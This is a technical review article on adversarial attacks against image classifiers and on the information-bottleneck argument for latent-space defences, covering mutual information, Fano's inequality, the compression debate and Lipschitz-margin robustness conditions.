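# Label information in latent representations and adversarial robustness: the information-bottleneck argument and its limits

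## Adversarial perturbations, latent representations and mutual information

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. The standard target is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a label such as "panda". Changing the pixels in a well-chosen pattern, by amounts too small for a person to notice, makes the network output the wrong label. Most defences try to harden the network against changes to the raw image. Some work instead on the network's internal description of the image, a list of numbers computed partway between the pixels and the label. One information-theoretic argument for this approach is that the internal description can hold more information about the correct label than the pixels do, in fewer numbers, and that both properties should make it harder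 to attack.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip a network's prediction, and found one that was hard to see for every network and every image they studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, a tailored distortion of about 0.06 per pixel (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hard for a person to read but only reduced accuracy to 51%. Researchers are still studying the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts with a picture of a panda and a copy that looks identical but that the classifier gets wrong.

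An adversarial perturbation of an input x with correct label y is a vector δ, within some size limit, for which the classifier f gives f(x + δ) ≠ y. A norm measures the size of δ as a single length. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any coordinate, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the straight-line length of δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. For colour images with values between 0 and 1, a common budget is 8/255 (about 0.031) in the max norm, which lets the attacker change every value at once by up to about 3% of its range.

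Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, define adversarial risk as the probability that a misclassified point exists anywhere within ε of a random input. Nobody can check every point within ε in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

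### Attacks, and defences that only look strong

The standard attack that needs the least computation takes one gradient step. The gradient of the model's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the input shows which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in that direction, which turns the input x into x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this fast gradient sign method raised a one-layer classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

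Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from many random starting points around each image, since a search that stalls from one start may succeed from another. On a handful of test images, they used 100,000 restarts and reached very similar loss values almost every time. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better.

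Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can still fail badly when its step size or loss function suits the model poorly. They proposed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient-based search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and an attack that uses no gradients and only queries the model. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, scores its entries with AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reported that the leaderboard had more than 120 models.

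Many of these inflated scores come from gradient obfuscation. A model with obfuscated gradients looks robust only because its gradients fail to guide the attack, while adversarial examples still exist within the budget. In a simple example from Croce and Hein, a network's raw output scores are so large that it assigns its chosen label a probability very close to 1. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the model's decisions, and the measured robustness falls.

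Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the problem to three sources: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. They built a counter-attack for each. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one in part. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against a model as it learns and trains the model on them, held up. Mądry and colleagues had framed it as a contest between two optimisations,

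min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker picks the worst δ, and training picks the weights that do best against it. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 47% accuracy in the tests by Athalye and colleagues at a budget of 0.031. That is far from solved, but the number was real.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscation:

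- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.
- Attackers who can only query the model (black-box) beat attackers with full access to it (white-box).
- An unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero.
- Random search turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

A defence can show none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation and still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list does not cover every case and is not a conclusive test. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, rely on two further checks. The first is to keep adding PGD restarts and see whether robust accuracy keeps falling. The second is to attack with ε = 0.5, which is large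 enough to turn every image solid grey, so accuracy above chance means that the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

### Encoder, latent representation and classifier head

Any layered network can be cut in two. The part before the cut, called the encoder, turns the input X into a vector Z. The part after it, called the classifier head, turns Z into a predicted label Ŷ. Z is the latent representation, and the space of its possible values is the latent space. Capital letters denote random quantities, so X is an image drawn at random and Y is its correct label. The designer chooses where to cut, so a network has as many candidate latent representations as it has hidden layers.

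"Dimension" can mean three things here. The input dimension is the number of coordinates of X, which is 784 for an MNIST digit. The latent dimension is the number of coordinates of Z, which is 256 in an MNIST network that Korshunova and colleagues studied. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data really vary. It is usually much smaller than the input dimension, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together and the corners of a digit image are nearly always blank.

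*Deep Latent Defence* (2019) is a typical defence built on Z. An encoder projects the output of an intermediate layer into a lower-dimensional latent space, and training pulls images of the same class together there. At test time, the system finds each image's nearest neighbours among the training data in that space and flags the image as adversarial if those neighbours belong to a different class. The method also uses adversarial training.

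An attacker on such a system normally still changes the image, and the encoder carries the change through to Z. In other systems, the attacker can change Z directly. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) considers a mobile device that runs the encoder and sends Z over a wireless link to a server, which runs the head. Someone who intercepts the link can add a perturbation to Z. The perturbation budget then no longer has its usual meaning, because pixel values have a fixed range and the coordinates of Z do not.

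### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely classes have an entropy of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats.

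Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. This quantity is the label information of Z. The corresponding quantity for the input, I(X;Z), is the input information, and compression means making it small. The information bottleneck is the aim of keeping label information high while keeping input information low.

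Suppose half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a single feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, whichever animal it is. Before looking at the feature, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the observer is 95% sure, and the uncertainty left over is

0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The feature and the label therefore share about 0.71 bits, which means that a 5% error rate removes almost 30% of the information.

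Leftover uncertainty cannot be negative, so label information cannot exceed the entropy of the label. In a problem with ten balanced classes, no representation holds more than 3.32 bits about the label, however many coordinates it has. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and that reversible transformations do not change it. The mutual information stays the same if every coordinate of Z is multiplied by a thousand, or if the feature in the example is replaced with one that disagrees with the label 95% of the time.

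### Two inequalities: data processing and Fano

The encoder computes Z from X and has no other access to the label. In the language of probability, Y → X → Z is a Markov chain: given X, the variable Z has no further dependence on Y. The data processing inequality follows:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

Processing the input cannot add information about the label. The proof takes a few lines. Consider the information that X and Z together hold about Y, and split it in two ways:

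I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z).

The term I(Y;Z|X), the information that Z adds about Y once X is known, is zero because Z depends on Y only through X. Therefore I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z). The last term is the label information that the encoder discards. It cannot be negative, so I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X), with equality only when the encoder discards no label information.

In the cat-and-dog example, let X be the feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and let Z be a noisy copy of X that flips it 10% of the time. Z then agrees with the label 86% of the time and has about 0.42 bits of label information, compared with 0.71 for X. No later stage that works from Z alone can recover the lost information. Likewise, a layer of a deep network that works only from the previous layer's output cannot recover label information missing from that output.

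Fano's inequality links label information to accuracy. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking how much uncertainty about Y can remain for someone who has seen the guess Ŷ. First there is the question of whether the guess is right. With an error probability of P, this carries H₂(P) bits, where H₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction P of the time, the truth is one of the other M − 1 classes, and that adds at most log₂(M − 1) bits. So

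H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

For balanced classes a looser version is easier to use. The head computes Ŷ from Z, so by the data processing inequality Ŷ holds no more label information than Z, and

accuracy ≤ (I(Y;Z) + 1) / log₂ M,

with information in bits. If Z holds only 2 of the 3.32 bits in a ten-class problem, no head can exceed 90% accuracy. The sharper form lowers this ceiling to about 81%. With two classes the looser version is useless, because its ceiling is never below 100%, but the sharper one is exact in the cat-and-dog example: 0.71 bits force an error rate of at least 5%.

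Fano's inequality also implies that a classifier can be highly accurate only if Z holds a lot of information about the label. If a classifier is right 99% of the time on ten balanced classes, Z must hold at least 3.21 of the possible 3.32 bits of label information. The inequality does not guarantee that a particular head will come close to the accuracy ceiling it sets, and the head may fall well short. The probabilities in the inequality are also averages over the input distribution, which is normally the unperturbed one.

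### The argument in three premises

The case for defending a network in its latent space rests on three premises:

1. A latent space can carry more label information than the input.
2. A representation with more label information is harder to attack.
3. A space of fewer dimensions gives the attacker less room.

None of them implies another, and the evidence that bears on each is different, so each needs a separate test.

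Premise 1 draws on *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015), which proposed describing every layer of a network by its label information and its input information. The intuition is that pixels carry a lot of background, lighting and noise unrelated to the label, and that a trained encoder removes much of it. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper contains the most explicit version of the wider argument, cautiously write that latent representations often contain "richer semantic information" and less information irrelevant to the task. Their claim describes the mix of information in Z, whereas Premise 1 is about the total amount of label information, and any reading of it has to account for the data processing inequality.

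Zhang and colleagues support premise 2 with a short derivation. They measure a whole network's robustness by I(Y;Ŷ), the mutual information between the true label and the predicted one. By the data processing inequality, I(Y;Z) is an upper bound on I(Y;Ŷ), and they conclude that label information quantifies robustness at the layer that produces Z. The argument has some merit, since an attack that ruins the predictions must also lower the mutual information between predictions and labels. But it depends on whether label information in ordinary data constrains what happens at the unusual inputs that an attacker searches for.

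The reasoning behind premise 3 is partly geometric. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. Doubling the number of inputs therefore doubles the shift, although no single input moves further. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion statistically. In their theorem, the label information that remains after an attack equals an ideal value minus a penalty that grows with the number of distinct values Z can take. They add that shrinking the latent space too far also lowers the ideal value. Premise 3 does not specify which dimension matters. An encoder may reduce 784 pixels to 256 coordinates, but an attacker who works on the image can still change all 784 pixels.

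## What Tishby and Zaslavsky said about label information in hidden layers

Tishby and Zaslavsky wrote their 2015 paper to explain why deep networks classify so well, and they did not discuss adversarial attacks in it. They started from the intuition behind premise 1, that most of the detail in an image is irrelevant to its label, and proposed that each hidden layer should discard some of that detail and keep what helps to predict the label. Premise 1 also makes a claim about the total amount of label information, which they address with an explicit inequality.

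### Layers as a Markov chain

Tishby and Zaslavsky treat a network with m hidden layers as a chain,

Y → X → Z₁ → Z₂ → … → Zₘ → Ŷ,

in which each layer works only from the previous layer's output. The data processing inequality then holds at every step, which gives their equation 4:

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z₁) ≥ I(Y;Z₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;Zₘ) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ).

From input to output, label information can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise.

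In many image tasks, the image determines the label, as it nearly always does for a clearly written digit. In that case H(Y|X) = 0 and I(Y;X) equals the entropy of the label, which is the most label information a hidden layer can contain.

Training an encoder on thousands of labelled images does not make its output more informative about an image's label than the image itself. The encoder's weights do contain knowledge from the training images, but they are the same for every input, so they cannot be used to tell a cat picture from a dog picture without the picture itself. I(Y;X) also measures how informative an image is to someone who already knows exactly how images and labels are related, and that person would learn nothing from the training labels.

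The ordering between layers depends on the architecture. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, points out that residual connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layers to a deeper one, break the Markov chain. A deep layer can then have label information that an intermediate layer dropped, because part of its input bypassed that layer. It still cannot have more label information than X has, because all of its input is computed from X.

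### The bottleneck objective and the information plane

Keeping label information is easy on its own, because a layer that copies its input keeps all of it. The information bottleneck objective therefore puts a price on everything the layer keeps:

minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the input information and the second is the label information. The positive number β sets how many bits of input information one bit of label information is worth. A small β favours compression and a large β favours detail. (Some later authors attach β to the input information instead, which reverses its meaning.)

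The objective is easy to work out for a network with four possible inputs. Let X be two fair coin flips, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The label Y is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). The first hidden layer has two units, a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the second has a single unit, z = a + b.

| Representation | Input 00 | Input 01 | Input 10 | Input 11 | Input information | Label information |
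|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| (a, b) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

X, the first hidden layer and z each carry 1 bit of label information, which is the whole entropy of Y. The input information falls because the first layer merges the inputs 00 and 11, and the second merges 01 and 10. With β = 2, the objective is 0 for X, −0.5 for the first hidden layer and −1 for z. No representation has a lower objective than z for any β above 1. Below 1, keeping a bit of label information raises the objective more than it lowers it, so the best representation is a constant.

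The general solution follows the same logic. The ideal encoder assigns an input x to a value z with a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−β D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the label probabilities given x differ from the label probabilities given z. Two inputs with the same label probabilities, such as 00 and 11, have the same chance of landing on each value of z, so nothing in Z distinguishes them.

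Tishby and Zaslavsky place every layer as a point on the information plane, a chart with input information on one axis and label information on the other. (Their figure plots label information lost on the second axis, so it is flipped vertically.) The XOR network starts at (2, 1) and moves through (1.5, 1) to (1, 1), losing input information but no label information. A layer that kept only x₁ would also compress the input to 1 bit, but it would sit at (1, 0), because one flip alone gives no information about whether the two match. No later layer could recover the lost label information. Tishby and Zaslavsky drew a hypothetical path for a typical network and did not measure a real one.

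### Premise 1 read literally

Tishby and Zaslavsky also write that the input "contains more information about the target variable Y than the hidden layers". Premise 1, read literally, is the opposite claim.

The literal premise is a reading of the theory, and it would be unfair to attribute it to the defence papers introduced earlier. Zhang and colleagues print the inequality in the correct direction, with the most label information in the input. *Deep Latent Defence* contains no argument from mutual information. The mistake is easy to make, however. Alomrani prints the chain of inequalities with every sign reversed, so label information appears to grow from layer to layer, although the accompanying text correctly says that it disappears with depth.

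A better version of premise 1 has to start from the assumptions behind mutual information, which are that the reader knows the exact joint distribution of images and labels and has unlimited computing power to apply that knowledge. A real classifier has a finite training set and a fixed architecture. If we drop either assumption, a hidden layer can, in a sense, offer more label information than the input.

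### What a finite sample can support

In practice, a learner has only n examples from the joint distribution and must estimate the label information from them. Tishby and Zaslavsky take over a bound that Shamir, Sabato and Tishby proved in 2010. If Î is the estimate, K is the number of distinct values that Z can take and |Y| is the number of classes, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ Î(Y;Z) + O(K|Y| / √n),

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". A companion bound for the input information has an error of order K/√n. The inequality as they print it only limits how far the true value can lie above the estimate. A learner needs the opposite guarantee, since the danger is that the true label information is much lower than the estimate. Zhang and colleagues quote a two-sided version with the same error term, which covers both.

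To see why K matters, suppose that someone labels 10,000 photographs by flipping a coin. The true label information is zero for any representation. But no two photographs in the sample are identical, so each photograph determines its label within the sample, and the estimate is 1 bit. If a single yes-or-no feature replaces each photograph, such as whether it is brighter than average, each answer covers about 5,000 photographs whose labels split almost evenly. The estimate is then close to the true value of zero.

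If K rises from 10 to 1,000, the error term in the bound becomes 100 times larger, and shrinking it again takes 10,000 times as many examples. A 28-by-28 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ values, a number with 1,889 digits, so the bound guarantees nothing for raw pixels. However, the bound does not depend on the size of the input space, so a compressed Z is equally easy to estimate whether it comes from a thumbnail or a large photograph.

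Tishby and Zaslavsky then replace the count K with an effective one, about 2 to the power I(X;Z). Each additional bit that Z keeps about the input doubles the effective K, and a learner needs four times as much data to compensate. They grant that the input has more label information than the hidden layers, but they argue that its representation is too complex for a learner to generalise from, and they conclude that compression is "necessary for generalization".

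Premise 1 can therefore become the claim that, from a given number of examples, a learner can establish more of the label information in a compressed layer than in the raw input. That version is consistent with equation 4. The word "necessary" is too strong, though, because the bound is a worst case and learning can succeed without a guarantee. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, point out that invertible networks perform strongly although they compress nothing, and that current generalisation bounds based on input information are too loose to guarantee anything.

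The bound also applies to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker chooses inputs that this distribution would hardly ever produce, and the proof does not cover them. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reuse the same error term in a theorem about robustness.

### What a limited classifier can extract

The second repair keeps the exact distribution but limits the classifier. Dubois and colleagues build on a quantity that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020 under the name V-information, where V is a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. The usable information in Z is

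I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − min over f in V of E[−log f(Y|Z)],

where f(Y|Z) is the probability that classifier f gives to the correct label. The last term is the average log loss of the best classifier in the family. If V contains every possible classifier, the smallest achievable loss is H(Y|Z) and the formula gives ordinary label information. A smaller family can only do worse, so usable information never exceeds label information. But it does not obey the data processing inequality, and computation can raise it.

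In the XOR network, computation raises the label information that V can use from zero to the maximum. Let V be logistic regression, a linear classifier that computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). To classify the inputs correctly, it needs low scores on 00 and 11 and high scores on 01 and 10. But the scores of 00 and 11 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of 01 and 10, so no choice of weights can score both 01 and 10 above both 00 and 11.

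The log loss turns this into an exact figure. It is log₂(1 + eˢ) when the label is 0 and log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when the label is 1, both of which are the same convex function, applied to s or to −s. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average point. Here the average point is

[s(00) + s(11) − s(01) − s(10)] / 4 = 0,

where the loss is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. So no linear classifier has an average loss below 1 bit, and one with all its weights at zero, which always answers "50%", attains it. The usable information in the input is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

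The same kind of classifier can instead take the single hidden unit z as its input. With the score 10z − 5, it assigns the correct label a probability of 99.3% on all four inputs. The loss is about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information in z is 1 bit. The hidden layers raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information with the label stayed at 1 bit.

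Tishby and Zaslavsky came close to this idea in explaining why networks need hidden layers. A single neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can only separate classes with a flat boundary. They show that such a boundary is optimal when the inputs are independent within each class. The XOR example violates this condition because each flip determines the other once the label is known, even though the two flips are independent overall. Real images violate it too, so the hidden layers have to transform the data until a flat boundary works. Premise 1 fits this part of their paper well if it is read as a statement about usable information.

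Reversible transformations don't change mutual information, so Dubois and colleagues note that by this measure a tangled representation is as good as a separated one if a reversible map connects the two, even when the classifier is a logistic regression. Their alternative, the decodable information bottleneck, restates both halves of the objective for a chosen family of classifiers, V. The encoder should let classifiers in V predict the label but stop them from telling apart two examples with the same label. To enforce the second condition, they assign arbitrary labels within each class and train extra heads to predict them, while the encoder learns to make those heads fail. They prove that if the input determines the label and both conditions hold exactly, any classifier in V that fits the training data as well as possible also reaches the lowest achievable test loss. Across 562 trained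 networks, how well a network met the second condition correlated strongly with how well it generalised.

Usable information is also easier to measure, because it requires only the loss of a trained classifier. The estimation error depends on how complex the family V is. Other researchers had used the same expression as a lower bound on mutual information, but Dubois and colleagues regard it as the right quantity to target.

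With this repair, whether the hidden layer Z has more information than the input X depends on the choice of classifier. Z has more when the same simple head is applied to both. The advantage disappears if the classifiers allowed on X include the whole network, because the encoder and head together extract from X everything that the head extracts from Z. An attacker who changes pixels is attacking this whole network.

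### Measuring information in a deterministic network

There is another problem with any study that claims to have measured how much information a layer holds. Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same image always produces the same Z. If a layer is also invertible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, then Z has exactly as much information about the label as the input does, however much the layer has rearranged the input.

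Exact invertibility is common on a finite dataset. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, explains that nearly every choice of weights sends the images of a dataset to distinct points in the latent space, because the images are so few compared with the points available. If X is then a random draw from the dataset, the label information of Z equals that of X, and the input information is the logarithm of the number of images. For 60,000 images, that is 15.9 bits in every layer and at every stage of training. If the pixels are instead modelled as continuous numbers, a noiseless layer with a common activation function, such as tanh, passes on infinitely many digits of its input, so I(X;Z) is infinite. Alomrani concludes that the bottleneck objective is then ill-posed.

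A small change to the XOR network produces the effect. If the first unit computes a = max(0, x₁ − 0.99x₂), the input 11 gives (0.01, 0) in the first hidden layer instead of (0, 0). All four inputs now have distinct representations, which raises the layer's information about the input from 1.5 to 2 bits. Nothing of practical importance has changed, and a linear classifier can recover the label as easily as before.

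Researchers who plot information planes usually get finite, changing numbers because they estimate the quantities rather than compute them exactly. The most common method is binning, which divides each unit's output range into intervals and treats all values in an interval as equal. With bins 0.1 wide, 0 and 0.01 fall into the same bin, and the estimate for the altered XOR layer returns to 1.5 bits. That may be a more sensible description of the layer, but it depends on the bin width and on how spread out the values are. Multiplying the layer's output by 100 would move the estimate back to 2 bits without changing the mutual information.

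Estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, although the true values never do. In one network that Geiger reviews, a layer with 2 units feeds a layer with 12, and the wider layer appears to have more information about the input than the narrower layer, its only source. This happens because 12 units have more possible combinations of bins than 2. If a study found more label information in a latent space than in the input, the cause would most likely be an estimation error of this kind.

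Known limits on label information provide a check on such estimates. Geiger cites an MNIST classifier with 96.93% accuracy whose last layer had an estimated label information of about 1 bit. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits. Zhang and colleagues ran five estimators on one layer of an MNIST network under a weak attack on that layer. The results ranged from 1.31 to 27.88, although label information cannot exceed 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats, in a ten-class problem. Three of the methods estimate a lower bound and the other two an upper bound, so the figures do not strictly contradict one another, but an upper bound of 27.88 is so far above the known maximum that it adds no information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are not exact, and they rely on the fact that all five fell as the attack grew stronger. That trend may well be informative, but the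 values are no basis for comparing how much label information two spaces hold.

### The dispute over compression

The best-known argument about the theory was over this problem of measurement. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network with tanh activations on an artificial task and tracked its layers across the information plane. They estimated the information by sorting each unit's output into 30 bins. The label information rose quickly at first, in what they called the fitting phase. Then the input information slowly fell, in a compression phase. They argued that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, drives the compression, and that compression is why deep networks generalise.

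Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment under other conditions. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount that compression appeared with activation functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh. When Saxe and colleagues retrained the same network with ReLU units, which output max(0, input) and have no upper limit, it classified about as well but did not compress. Geiger lists further counterexamples from the same work. Compression appeared in a tanh network that had badly overfitted, and also when training used the whole dataset at every step, without the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Two linear networks did not compress, though only one of them generalised well.

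The shape of the activation function explains much of the pattern. As a tanh network trains, its weights grow and its outputs cluster near −1 and 1, so most of the 30 bins empty and the estimate falls. ReLU outputs spread over a wider range during training, so they fill more bins of a fixed size and the estimate rises.

Goldfeld, Polyanskiy and colleagues took the objection further in 2019. The true information about the input in a deterministic network is constant or infinite, so a curve that rises and falls cannot show it, whichever side of the dispute plotted the curve. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every neuron, which makes the information finite and dependent on the weights, and developed an estimator with known accuracy. The noisy networks did compress during training, because images with the same label clustered more closely in the latent space until the noise blurred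 them together. Deterministic networks cluster in the same way, and the binned estimates had been measuring this clustering.

Geiger reviewed 20 such studies and similarly concluded that apparent compression on an information plane is often geometric, meaning that the points in latent space move closer together or form dense groups. Two planes drawn with different estimators are not comparable, even if their axes have the same names. Geiger found the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalisation less convincing than the evidence against it. In one of the reviewed studies, Nguyen and Choi avoided estimation by using units that switch on at random with known probabilities, which let them calculate input information and label information exactly. Both rose throughout training, and there was no compression phase even when they added a version of the bottleneck objective to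 the training loss.

### Newer definitions and measurements

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) try to rescue the theory by redefining compression. Their definition uses synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. The standard example is the XOR of two fair coin flips, where either flip alone gives 0 bits about the label and both together give 1 bit. Instead of I(X;Z), they penalise the information about the network's correct outputs that is available from single input features, or from all the features except one. With this definition, they found compression for all five activation functions they tested, including ReLU, while the standard definition showed it only for tanh. They saw similar behaviour in larger image networks on CIFAR-10.

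The result has less bearing on the original claim than it may seem to. The new term relates the inputs to the final output and does not measure what a hidden layer retains, so its decline cannot show that I(X;Z) declines. Westphal and colleagues estimate the term by binning because other methods would be too slow to run throughout training. They report that a second estimator reproduces the results. For the image networks, they first had to reduce 3,072 pixel values to 50 components. In their one experiment with adversarial examples, they trained small MNIST networks under one-step attacks. The new term stayed high when the attack was so strong that the network could hardly learn, and fell when training succeeded. It therefore indicates whether training failed rather than how well a trained network resists attack.

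In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka, Geiger and colleagues (2026) tested whether low input information and tight clusters occur together. They trained about 500 models with eight architectures on five datasets of images and text, and built noise into the networks to make the input information finite. Half of the set-ups added noise whose size the network learned for each input, and half multiplied the layer's values by random factors. To measure clustering, they divided the spread within classes by the squared distance between class centres, so a small score means tight, well-separated clusters.

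Input information and this score mostly moved in opposite directions, whereas they should rise and fall together if the two kinds of compression went together. The rank correlation on training data was −0.75 with added noise and −0.46 with multiplied noise, so models with less input information tended to have looser clusters. The correlation also varied between set-ups, and in three of those with multiplied noise it was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. Adilova and colleagues hypothesise that how well a model generalises affects both quantities.

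Adilova and colleagues use a toy model to show that low input information and tight clustering can occur separately. Input information can be low because the encoder maps images of a class to nearly the same point, or because heavy noise hides the differences between them. Only the first produces tight clusters. If the noise is small enough, even tightly clustered points remain distinguishable, so the input information stays high. Goldfeld and colleagues followed single networks during training with noise of a fixed size, while Adilova and colleagues compared finished models whose noise or clustering they had deliberately varied, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. However, pulling images of the same class together in latent space, as *Deep Latent Defence* does, does not by itself reduce input information, and a low estimate of input information is not evidence of well-separated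 classes.

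## Why label information does not determine robustness

Premise 2, that a representation with more label information is harder to attack, is partly right. A representation with too little label information cannot support a robust classifier. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy, and the upper bound that Fano's inequality places on ordinary accuracy also applies to robust accuracy.

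Premise 2 also requires robustness to increase with label information, but Fano's inequality does not guarantee this. Robust accuracy can be zero even when Z contains all the available label information.

### Mutual information does not depend on distance

Mutual information depends on how probable the values of two variables are, not on how far apart those values are, so reversible transformations of Z leave it unchanged. This invariance alone is not a problem, because a flexible head can undo such a transformation, so the best robust accuracy that any head can reach from Z is also unchanged.

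Invertible transformations of the input also leave mutual information unchanged. Suppose that X is a single number, 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog. X holds 1 bit of label information, and an attacker has to move it by 0.5 to reach the midpoint. If X is instead 0.001 for every dog, it still holds 1 bit, but a change of 0.0005 is enough. Pensia, Jog and Loh make the same point about data with many coordinates in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*. Shrinking the data along one direction should make features that rely on that direction less robust, but the standard bottleneck objective still selects the same features. The perturbation budget is a distance between inputs, and mutual information does not depend on such distances, so it cannot determine robustness.

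### The margin and stretching condition

A short derivation shows what does matter. Let g be the encoder, and suppose that it stretches distances by at most a factor of L (its Lipschitz constant):

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

Let the latent margin m(x) be the distance from g(x) to the nearest point in latent space where the head gives a different label. An attacker with budget ε can move the latent vector by at most Lε. So if

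m(x) > Lε,

the latent vector cannot reach a point with a different label, and the prediction is safe.

For a linear head, the margin is easy to compute. If class i has score sᵢ and weight vector wᵢ, the distance to the boundary between the correct class t and another class i is (sₜ − sᵢ)/‖wₜ − wᵢ‖. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the condition in this form: the prediction holds if sₜ − sᵢ is at least L‖wₜ − wᵢ‖ε for every other class i.

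Multiplying Z by a thousand multiplies both the margin m and L by a thousand, so the ratio m/L stays the same, as a measure of robustness should. The formula for label information contains neither m nor L, and a representation can have the maximum label information at any value of m/L.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because L is the largest stretch anywhere in the input space and the encoder may stretch much less around a particular image. The exact L of a large network is too hard to compute, so Tsuzuku and colleagues use an upper bound built from the individual layers. In an ordinarily trained network, this bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. The radius it guaranteed was roughly 80 times smaller than the perturbations found by DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

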